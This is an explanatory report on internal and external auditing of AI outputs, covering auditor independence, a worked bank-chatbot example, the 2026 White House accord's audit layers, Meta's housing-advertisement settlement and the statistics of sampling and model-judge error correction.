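# Internal and Third-Party Auditing of AI Outputs: Accountability, Impartiality and Transparency

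## What an audit of AI outputs is and who carries it out

An audit of AI outputs is a systematic examination of what an AI system produces, such as scores, rankings or written answers, against a stated criterion, with a reported conclusion. The people affected by the outputs can rarely do this themselves. A rejected job applicant, for example, sees only one decision, but checking whether a hiring tool treats similar applicants alike requires comparing many. Organisations that run AI systems therefore rely on their own staff to examine outputs continuously and on outside auditors to review the systems at intervals.

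AI auditing takes most of its vocabulary from older fields of auditing. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, documented process of gathering evidence and judging it objectively against a set of criteria. A management system is the set of policies and processes by which an organisation controls matters such as quality or environmental damage. The organisation being audited is the auditee. The criteria can be laws, industry standards or the auditee's own policies. Evidence consists of records, test results and statements that someone else could verify, and auditors usually work from a sample because their time is limited. The conclusion is the auditors' overall judgement after weighing all the findings.

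An AI auditor, as defined in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey, Raji and colleagues, 2022), delivers findings to the auditee, the public, or another body such as a regulator or a court. A report for a product manager will differ a good deal from one that an applicant could base a complaint on, even if the tests behind them are the same.

AI audits lack agreed criteria. Costanza-Chock and colleagues catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in the field and surveyed 152 people, of whom 56 had worked on an audit. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. "There are literally no standards", the internal audit lead of a social media company told them. Farley and Lansang (2025) point out in *AI Auditing*, a law-journal note, that a company can therefore choose a standard its system already meets and then announce that the system passed. As a partial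 remedy, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommends in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that auditors disclose their scope and method until agreed standards exist, because readers otherwise cannot understand or compare the results.

Several related activities produce evidence that an auditor can use, but are not audits themselves. Monitoring is the continuous observation of a live system, for example with an alarm that goes off when a chatbot's refusal rate jumps. Operators watch for changes, and nobody has to reach a verdict. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. It is useful for comparing systems, but a score has no bearing on compliance until someone sets a threshold and connects it to how people use the system. Red-teamers attack a system to find failures. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but does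 not show how often ordinary users encounter it. Certification comes after an audit, when a certifying body formally states that the auditee meets a standard.

### Outputs, internals and procedures

To audit the outputs of a tool that ranks job applicants, an auditor collects rankings, either from the employer's logs or by submitting invented applications, and compares them. Without knowing how the tool works, the auditor can check whether a CV falls in the ranking when only the name changes, and what share of the women and of the men reach the interview list. An auditor of the model's internals would instead read the code, inspect the training data and find out which features of a CV affect the score. An auditor of the company's procedures might not look at any rankings, and would ask who approved the tool, what tests they required first and what happens when an applicant complains.

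Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe two audits of hiring tools that differed in this way. Contractors for pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, examined its code and tested its performance on deliberately biased data. The audit firm ORCAA audited HireVue, another screening company, using the company's documentation and interviews with people inside and outside it. Someone who reads only that both companies "had an audit" learns very little, because the auditors examined different things.

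A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at the next. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Farley and Lansang recount that its engineers had edited the programs to make them neutral to particular terms, but this did not ensure that the programs would not sort candidates in some other discriminatory way. Output tests, by contrast, can reveal a disparity without explaining it. In a hypothetical example from Farley and Lansang, an auditor submits test applications to an insurer and finds that customers in certain parts of town consistently get higher premiums. The auditor needs access to the insurer's systems to trace the disparity to old accident data from a time when many young drivers lived there.

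Practitioners disagree about how much an audit can rely on outputs alone. Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked their respondents whether they agreed that bias audits should focus on disparate outcomes and that the code and method are unimportant. Auditors were much more willing than respondents overall to judge a system by its results. Only 33% of first-party auditors and 38% of third-party auditors disagreed with the statement, compared with 74% of all respondents.

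### First-, second- and third-party auditors

Auditors are usually classified by their relationship to the auditee. Costanza-Chock and colleagues define first-party auditors as the auditee's employees, second-party auditors as its contractors, and third-party auditors as those who have no contract with it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on EU audit policy, calls second-party audits "audits-as-a-service" and counts the big four accounting firms among the suppliers.

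Other authors use the same words differently, and the differences matter when a company advertises its audit.

| Who examines the system | Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Farley and Lansang | ISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | First party | Internal | First party |
| A firm that the company hires | Second party | External | First party if it acts on the company's behalf; third party if it is an independent certifier |
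| A customer checking its supplier | No separate label | No separate label | Second party |
| Researchers or journalists without a contract | Third party | Third party | No separate label |

The company pymetrics marketed an audit it had paid for as a "third-party audit". Many members of the research community where the audit had been presented protested in an open letter, because of the payment and because several pymetrics employees were co-authors. Payment alone disqualifies an auditor under the stricter scheme, but not under ISO's.

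Farley and Lansang, by contrast, hardly regard uninvited researchers as auditors at all. They argue that someone who can only guess at the data and the algorithm needs some cooperation from the company to achieve anything. Costanza-Chock and colleagues credit these outsiders with particular influence on public awareness of algorithmic harm. Both views can be right, because showing the public that a problem exists takes much less access than diagnosing and repairing it.

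From here on, "internal audit" means an audit by members of the auditee's staff who did not build or run what they examine, and who report to the board or its audit committee. This separation of roles is old. *Audit*, a glossary page of the EU's railway agency (ERA), reproduces an earlier ISO note that the people carrying out an audit must not be responsible for what they audit. "Third-party auditor" means an outside body, hired or not, with no stake in the system beyond the audit itself. Whether a firm fits that description has to be judged case by case, because auditees in other industries have compromised auditors by selecting, paying or employing them, according to *Outsider Oversight* (2022).

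Internal auditors generally have more access than external auditors but less credibility. They can read the logs and question the engineers without raising concerns about leaked trade secrets. But Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because practices vary between organisations and partly because companies rarely share the results. NTIA adds that entities may be more forgiving when they evaluate themselves, though it considers internal evaluation the more mature practice at present. It also relays a warning from industry that mandatory publication could make companies examine themselves less rigorously. Several interviewees told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that corporate lawyers resist audits because knowing about a problem creates liability for it.

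The survey figures mostly fit the trade-off between access and disclosure. No first-party auditor lacked the data or technical access they needed, whereas 50% of third-party auditors did. Half of the third-party auditors always published their results, while about 30% of first- and second-party auditors could do so half the time at most. Among second-party auditors, 58% lacked access they needed, slightly more than among third-party auditors, although Farley and Lansang expect hired auditors to have better access than uninvited ones. These percentages are based on only 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors, so the small gap between the last two groups is not meaningful, but the figures don't support the idea that a contract alone secures access.

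The trade-off is not inevitable. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites IT auditors, who routinely see complete operational records, and the Medical Device Single Audit Program, under which regulators have full access to the systems under audit. Regulators have this access even though medical device makers also have trade secrets.

### Impartiality and the other terms

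"Impartial" has two uses in this field. ISO applies it to audits and treats the auditor's independence as the basis of an audit's impartiality. Writers on AI also apply it to systems. An impartial hiring tool treats similar applicants alike, and an impartial chatbot treats similar political viewpoints alike. A system can be impartial in this sense even if its auditor is wholly dependent on the auditee, and the auditor may truthfully report that the system is fair. From here on, this report uses "impartiality" only for outputs and "independence" for the auditor's freedom from the auditee's influence over selection, pay, scope, access and publication.

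A system or safeguard is effective if it achieves its stated purpose in actual use. Transparency means that information is available about a system's design, data, decisions and use, and about how an auditor examined it and what the auditor found. Accountability means that an organisation must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. This definition is stricter than that of Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), who use the word in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* to mean being answerable for a system and its impacts. They stress that only organisations can be accountable, because algorithms are not moral or legal agents.

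### From outside tests to an internal framework

AI auditing began with outsiders testing systems already in use. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica analysed a tool that scored criminal defendants on their likelihood of reoffending and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at higher rates than white defendants. Two years later Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial analysis systems and found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. These tests greatly raised public awareness, but they came after the systems had been released and, in some cases, had harmed people.

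Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, responded with a procedure that a company's own audit team could follow before launch. They illustrated it with two invented products, a photo booth that fires when it detects a smile and a screening tool for child abuse. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for and which principles it should meet, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They barely touch the system itself.
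2. **Mapping.** They record who built which part, interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering method for listing the ways in which a product could fail and what would follow. For the photo booth, one such failure is that it passes over autistic people or people from cultures with other habits of smiling.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents that should already exist, chiefly the model card, which describes how a model was built and performs for different groups, and the datasheet, which does the same for a dataset. The datasheet for the smile detector reveals that over three-quarters of the faces belong to people aged 45 or younger.
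4. **Testing.** They try to provoke the failures on their list and rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles from the first stage, agree a plan of repairs with the engineers and write the audit report. The photo booth might go ahead after retraining on more varied faces; the company might cancel the child abuse tool.

The framework's strength is its paper trail, which lets a later reviewer reconstruct who decided what. Its standard for judging products is weaker, because auditors measure the product against the company's own declared principles, and Raji and colleagues don't specify how large a gap between groups is tolerable. They also concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they examine, and that in aviation or pharmaceuticals internal audits are only part of a wider system of checks.

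That wider system was still largely missing from the research literature several years later. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on "system integration" audits, which examine how an AI model works with other components, its users and other systems. They compared these audits with those in aerospace, where independent outsiders audit against a fixed standard. Nearly 75% of the AI audits took an internal approach, over half of the documents specified no explicit auditor role, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches to measuring 33 qualities. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

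Their sample covers only one class of audit, the searches date from November 2024, and about two-thirds of the documents propose a method without applying an existing one, so the figures are a better guide to what researchers were publishing than to what companies were doing. The figures on standards, though, match what practising auditors had told Costanza-Chock and colleagues some years earlier.

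## How continuous internal audits and periodic external reviews fit together

Companies that combine internal and external audits usually arrange them in layers, with each group of auditors checking both the AI system and the previous group's work. A bank, for example, might do this for a chatbot that answers customers' questions about fees.

The staff who run the chatbot make the first check, which is not yet internal audit because they are checking their own product. Every day they grade a random sample of its answers against a written rule, such as one that fails any answer quoting the wrong fee. A model judge (a language model that grades another system's outputs) may do most of the grading, with people grading the doubtful cases. If failures reach a set limit, an alarm goes off and someone has to find the cause.

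Internal auditors then test whether the daily check works. They check whether the sample covers all conversations, including those in other languages. They can add answers with known errors to the day's sample and count how many the graders catch. They also review old alarms to see whether anyone investigated them and whether the fix lasted.

The external auditor might come once a year or before a major release. Repeating everything would take too long, so the auditor regrades part of the sample and recalculates the failure rate from the original counts. The auditor also tests the records, for example by looking for 50 conversations from the bank's complaints file in the log from which staff draw their daily samples. If some are missing, the samples were not drawn from all the traffic, and the failure rate might be wrong for every day of the year.

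Finally, a committee of directors from outside management receives both reports. If the internal auditors found the grading sound and the external auditor found that it missed a third of the errors, the committee can ask both why they disagree. It sets a deadline for fixing the grading, and the internal auditors report at a later meeting on whether the fix worked. Without such a committee, the findings would go to the managers whose work the auditors criticise.

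### What a daily check catches and what it misses

Suppose 1% of the chatbot's answers are normally wrong, and a software update raises the rate to 2%. Staff grade 1,000 answers a day, and an alarm goes off if they find 20 or more wrong answers. Before the update, they find about 10 on an average day. The chance of finding 20 or more is about 1 in 300, so they get a false alarm roughly every ten months. After the update, the average is 20 and the alarm has a 53% chance of going off each day, so staff notice the change in about two days on average.

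An external auditor who comes once a year would find the same fault an average of six months after the update, because the update could happen at any time between visits. If the chatbot gives 50,000 answers a day, the update adds 500 wrong answers daily. There would be about 1,000 extra errors before the daily check catches the fault, and about 90,000 before the yearly review does.

The bank can have fewer false alarms if it accepts a longer delay. With a limit of 25 failures, false alarms would occur less than once in fifty years, but staff would need six or seven days to notice the update. Smaller changes also take longer to detect. With a limit of 20, a rise to 1.5% goes unnoticed for about eight days. These figures assume that answers fail independently, but one outdated price list could spoil dozens of answers on the same day, which would make daily counts vary more and false alarms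 more common.

They also assume that the grading rule is right. Suppose another 4% of the answers quote the correct fee but fail to mention that the customer is exempt from it. The graders pass these answers because the rule only covers wrong fees. The true failure rate is 5%, but the bank's records show 1%, and would still show 1% if the omissions doubled. Grading 10,000 answers a day would make the 1% estimate more precise but would still miss the omissions.

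The internal auditors could easily miss this too if they only test whether the graders apply the rule. The external auditor's job is to question the rule itself. An auditor who independently decided what a correct answer must contain, and then regraded 500 answers that the staff had passed, would find about 20 that omit the exemption. An auditor who used the bank's rule would repeat the bank's mistake and confirm the figure of 1%.

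### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI), in which the companies promised an arrangement of this kind for frontier models, the most capable ones. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. The original document gave no dates for them, but the companies agreed dates on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The December list of companies names SpaceX instead of xAI; Elon Musk leads both.

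| Layer | What the accord asks for | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
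| Internal team | Check that the controls work as intended and that staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

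The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor could start work without settled standards to audit against. The board committees are to meet by the day the standards are due. An auditor hired in late December can hardly have examined much by then, so the first compliance reviews will probably depend on what the companies' own staff report.

In the September accord, the internal team checks whether other people's monitoring works. But according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". If the new teams do the monitoring themselves, the companies will have two groups in the first layer, which monitors, and none in the second, which checks the monitoring. This may only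 be loose drafting, and the companies' roadmaps should make the internal team's role clearer.

Stan points out that the agreement sets no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and receive the report in 2028. There is also no penalty for missing a date. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He also told reporters that it would be very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models, which is roughly what the third layer requires an auditor to do.

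The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and they acknowledged in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. "This is a start", Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters. For now, each company decides how to set up its own layers of auditing.

### Design choices for an internal audit function

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) had already covered some of those decisions in detail when the companies signed. It sets out the options for what would become the accord's second layer. Its comparisons are informed judgements about what should work, based on auditing standards and experience in other industries, chiefly finance, rather than on audit results at AI companies.

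An AI company first has to decide what its internal auditors should examine. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. A model audit tests, for example, whether the model's filters block dangerous answers when someone tries to get around them. It gives the most direct evidence about danger, but that evidence goes out of date quickly because attackers keep finding new methods. A systems audit tests whether the logs record what they should, whether alarms reach someone and whether the company could contain an incident. Its findings stay current longer because companies change their infrastructure less often than their models, but they don't show how often attacks succeed. A governance audit examines who can approve or stop a release. It is the cheapest of the three, and its findings stay current longest.

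A governance audit can also be the most misleading. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented its risks and had policies for handling incidents, but attackers got in through known vulnerabilities it had not patched. An auditor who read only the documents might have given the company a good report.

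A company can staff its internal audits with employees, an outside firm, or both. Employees know the systems, can follow a repair over months, and don't need to share secrets outside the company. However, people outside the company may feel that it is judging its own work, and an engineer who moves from the safety team to internal audit could end up auditing controls they designed. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for such moves. An outside firm can start quickly and brings established methods, but it knows less about how the company works, needs access to sensitive material, and may be selling consulting services to the same client.

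Gomez and colleagues lean towards the combination, in which a chief audit executive on the company's staff plans the audits and brings in specialists for particular tasks. The most sensitive material can then stay with the executive. This arrangement requires more coordination, and there is a risk that nobody is fully responsible for a finding. Companies can also change their approach as they grow. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, later shared it with an outside firm, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

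In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. AI companies change faster. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so about three would come out between yearly audits. They consider annual audits adequate for governance and for stable systems. For the riskiest areas, they suggest audits every three or six months, at least after a serious incident, though this is rare even in dangerous industries. Each audit takes weeks and pulls the same engineers away from their safety work.

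They also recommend unscheduled reviews, which can give a limited verdict on a new problem within six to eight weeks. This is quick for an audit but about half the time between two releases. Only continuous auditing keeps up with the models, and it needs a large initial investment and people to check the automated tests. Gomez and colleagues treat it as an addition to periodic audits. This fits the bank example, where the daily count catches a change within days, but only if somebody has examined the rule behind it.

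**Information access.** Auditors could see any of four kinds of information:

- policies and organisation charts;
- internal reports and the designs of controls;
- staff interviews, incident records and the results of internal tests;
- logs, code, model evaluations and monitoring systems.

An auditor can use the first two to establish that the company has a procedure for incidents, but needs the other two to learn whether anyone followed it. The other two would also do the most damage if they leaked. Possible compromises are to give different auditors different levels of access, to let them read material in a sealed environment where they can't copy it, or to limit how long and how much they can read. These restrictions make more sense for a visiting specialist than for the internal auditors, whose main advantage is that they can look at anything.

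The chief audit executive should report directly to the board, which approves the audit plan. If the executive reported to the head of product instead, that manager could narrow an audit or withhold its results. Developers who have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already have to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risks and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can choose who does the assessing.

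An external auditor of AI outputs could repeat all of the internal auditors' work, which would double the cost, or simply accept it, which would add little. Financial auditors have long faced the same choice. They may use the work of a competent and sufficiently objective internal audit team, but they have to redo some of it, and they rely on it less where the matter calls for more judgement. They remain solely responsible for their own opinion.

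At the bank, this would let the external auditor accept most of the internal auditors' checks on whether the daily sample was random, after repeating a few of them. The external auditor should decide independently what counts as a failure, since a mistake in the internal definition would carry through to every later layer of review. Relying on internal work is also less justified when the auditor can't see the evidence. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly.

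### Meta's housing advertisements

The White House accord is too new to have results, but Meta operated for years under a similar arrangement with numerical targets and court oversight. In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued the company over housing advertisements on Facebook. An advertiser chooses a target audience, and Meta's algorithms determine which of those people see the advertisement. The department alleged that the algorithms relied in part on characteristics such as race and sex, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. It was the department's first case challenging algorithmic bias under that law. Meta denied liability but settled the day the suit was filed, and the court approved the agreement on 27 June.

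Under the settlement described in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also had to stop using one targeting tool for housing advertisements and build a system to reduce demographic disparities in who saw them. If the department found the new system inadequate, the settlement would end and the lawsuit would continue. In January 2023 the department accepted Meta's design, the Variance Reduction System. The department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced numerical targets and named the consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta had proposed, as the outside reviewer. Meta had to give Guidehouse any information it needed to verify compliance, and the court would settle disputes over what information was needed.

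Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth report on the case, sets out the measure. An impression is one display of an advertisement to one user. For each housing advertisement, Meta compared the impressions it actually delivered with those it would have delivered if they had matched the eligible audience. That audience consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms. The variance is half the sum of the differences between the groups' shares:

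variance = ½ × (|eligible share − actual share| for the first group + the same for every other group)

If men make up 60% of the eligible audience but receive 70% of the impressions, the two shares differ by 10 percentage points for both men and women, and the variance is 10%. Meta took users' sex from their profiles. It doesn't store their race, so it estimated race or ethnicity from surname and area of residence. It also added random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

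The targets are for coverage, the percentage of advertisements whose variance stays within a limit of either 10% or 5%. They rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. The table covers advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

| Group and variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, Sept–Dec 2023 | Result, May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
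| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| Race/ethnicity, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Race/ethnicity, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

In both periods, Meta also met all four separate targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. Compliance still allowed large disparities. In the summer of 2024, about one in six housing advertisements had a variance above 10% for race or ethnicity.

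Every four months Meta sent a compliance report to the department and to Guidehouse, which verified it. In one of its two checks, Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every advertisement from Meta's totals, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly in both periods. This confirms the arithmetic but not the totals, because Guidehouse had no records of individual users or impressions to check them against.

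To get around this, Guidehouse tested the process that produced the totals. It invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing advertisements, had Meta run them through its sampling and race-estimation software, and compared the output with its own calculations. According to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024), Meta was looking into the test results when it discovered a fault in the live version of its sampling software, which drew a daily sample of up to 6,000 users to measure each eligible audience. Between 24 November and 31 December 2023, about a tenth of the samples contained fewer than three-quarters of the users Meta had requested. Meta's software is designed to raise an alert if more than 1% of a day's requests fall that far short, but the company found the problem because of the external test.

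Guidehouse then estimated whether the small samples could have changed the verdict, and concluded that they could not, because Meta had exceeded its targets by more than the possible error. By the summer of 2024 the sampling worked almost perfectly. In the later report, Guidehouse recorded a failure for every advertisement with a doubtful sample or inconsistent impression counts. This lowered coverage for race or ethnicity at the 10% limit from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target.

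Here the external review improved the internal check, as intended. But Guidehouse's task was to verify compliance with the agreed measure, and that measure had weaknesses. *External evaluation of discrimination mitigation efforts*, a 2025 paper by outside researchers, criticises the settlement for counting impressions instead of people. Suppose men and women each make up half of an eligible audience, and Meta shows an advertisement once to each of 500 men and five times to each of 100 women. Both groups receive 500 impressions, so the variance is zero, although five times as many men as women have seen the advertisement.

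The researchers also object that Meta could comply by showing housing advertisements to fewer people overall, or by applying the system only to small advertisers. The terms permitted both, which made the criterion weak whether or not Meta did either. When the researchers tested the system with real advertisements, it reduced variance, but advertisers paid more for each person they reached. Guidehouse could confirm Meta's coverage to a tenth of a percentage point without checking any of this. The bank's grading rule had the same problem, but in Meta's case the Justice Department and a court had approved the rule.

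Meta's obligations were due to end on 27 June 2026. The Department of Justice's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports and no return to litigation. Because of its date, the page has no results for the final 22 months of the term and no closing assessment of whether the system had worked. The court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, shows no filings after January 2023, so it records no dispute over information and no request to end the oversight early.

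## What a sample of outputs can prove, and what access adds

If an auditor reads 3,000 of the 10 million answers that a chatbot gives in a day and finds them all correct, it is still logically possible that almost all the others are wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calculates the range of error rates compatible with a partly checked set of outputs. When few outputs have been checked, that range includes nearly every possible rate. The auditor can conclude more only if the answers were chosen at random, because a random sample without failures would be unlikely if failures were common.

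### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of all answers are failures and the auditor reads n answers at random. Each has a probability of 1 − p of being correct, so the probability that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

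p ≈ 3/n

If a sample of 3,000 outputs contains no failures, the rule of three says the failure rate could still be up to 0.1% at 95% confidence. In a system that produces 10 million outputs a day, that would be 10,000 failures a day, and the sample can't distinguish this from zero failures.

Drug regulators use the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a side effect nobody suffered in a trial may still exist, so 3/n serves as the upper limit on its frequency. The rule also applies to subgroups, where n is the size of the subgroup. If only 60 of the 3,000 clean answers were in Spanish, up to 5% of the system's Spanish answers could be wrong.

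Many AI safety tests are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of test prompts. The largest has 2,100 prompts, but ruling out a harm rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000. A model with that rate would give no harmful answers on a set of 313 prompts 73% of the time. Seven of the eight sets are large enough to rule out a rate of 1%, which takes 299 prompts.

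The calculation also assumes independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares AI developers' published results and finds that the developers count different things. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, whereas Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can simply replace n in the formula. Three thousand attempts at one task are poor evidence about other tasks, and a reported "0%" without a count does not establish any particular limit.

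The result also depends on the definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts failures in use by multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. In its tests, 6.1% of answers from the model GPT-OSS were gibberish. Another model, Gemma, produced almost no gibberish but more often failed to refuse, in 14.1% of its answers. Only the broadest of the paper's three definitions counts gibberish as a failure, so the prediction for GPT-OSS changes a good deal with the definition.

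An auditor also has to decide what to presume when evidence is limited. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and gives it up only on strong evidence. If the auditor presumes that a system complies, the company gains by handing over little data, because a system with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of showing no failures in a sample of 100 answers. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the company has to supply the 3,000 clean answers.

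Cen and Alur point out that a test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm it. New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools require enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't state what the test should presume. If the test presumes that an employer's tool is fair, and it is, the result will be significant only by false alarm, about 5% of the time at the usual threshold, however much data the employer provides.

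### Comparing two groups

Detecting a difference between groups usually takes many more outputs than detecting a common failure. Suppose an auditor reads n answers to customers in each of two groups, and about a share p of the answers in each group are wrong. The measured gap between the groups then has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap d at the usual 5% significance level, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

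n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d² per group

If about 5% of answers are wrong and the auditor wants to detect a gap of one percentage point, the audit needs 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 7,600 answers per group. Detecting a gap of half a point would take four times as many. With 500 answers per group, the auditor could reliably detect only gaps of about four points, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the groups have equal error rates. The same sampling noise affects the impact ratios used in hiring audits.

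More comparisons also bring more false alarms. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on an even-handed system has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Cen and Alur warn that false alarms get harder to control when auditors repeat their tests over time and don't know in advance how many they will run.

### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection, so the auditor needs a complete list of outputs to draw from. This is why the external auditor in the bank example looked for complaints in the log before trusting the daily failure rate.

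In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the outputs into groups, draws at random within each and weights the results by each group's share of all outputs. Suppose 90% of the bank's answers are in English and 10% in Spanish. The auditor reads 1,000 of each and finds 8 failures in English and 28 in Spanish. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 2.8% = 1.0%. Pooling the 2,000 answers without weights would give 1.8%, because Spanish makes up half the sample but a tenth of the bank's answers.

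Stratifying can make an estimate less precise if the auditor divides the sample badly among the groups. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits of 200 answers. When the audits drew equal numbers from each group, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points. When they sampled each group in proportion to its size, the error was 2.5 points, slightly better than the 2.8 or so expected from a simple random sample. The models' stated confidence was often far too high, but this didn't bias the estimates because the audits used it only to group the answers.

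A targeted sample contains outputs that someone chose because they looked likely to fail, such as answers that customers complained about or responses to a red team's prompts. If 50 of 200 hostile prompts produce a bad answer, the failure rate is 25% for that list. Nobody knows how often customers send similar prompts, so the 25% can't be converted into a failure rate for the whole system. Targeted samples are still the best way to find rare failures. A random sample of 3,000 answers will almost certainly contain no example of a fault that affects one answer in a million, but a tester looking for that fault may trigger it in an afternoon.

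### Correcting the errors of a model judge

Reading 7,600 answers per group is slow, so auditors often leave it to a model judge. The judge's sensitivity is the share of failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers it passes. Suppose 1% of answers are failures, the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 98%. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are failures, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 good answers, which is 198. The measured failure rate is therefore 2.88%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flagged answers are good.

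Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula from 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Written for failures, it is:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 1%. The result is only as accurate as the two error rates used. If the auditor assumed a specificity of 98.5%, the corrected rate would be 1.6%, and at 97% it would be slightly below zero, which is impossible.

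To measure the judge's error rates, people have to label a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. In this example, Lee and colleagues' variance formula implies that a margin of error of ±0.5 points requires labeling about 3,900 good answers and 85 failures, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of others. At a failure rate of 1%, people would have to read about 8,500 random answers to find 85 failures. If they graded random answers themselves, they would need only about 1,500 for the same margin, so using the judge would take more human work.

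This is a hard case because failures are rare, and even a few false alarms outnumber them. The correction saves the most labour when about half the outputs fail. Savings were also uncommon in experiments. Choi and colleagues paired eight models as judges and test-takers, and using a judge took fewer human labels than direct grading in only 6 of 56 pairs on a text test and in none on a test with images. Lee and colleagues found no saving with any of seven judges in a comparison of chatbot answers, though the stronger judges came close. On an easier benchmark, a fairly small judge was good enough to save labour.

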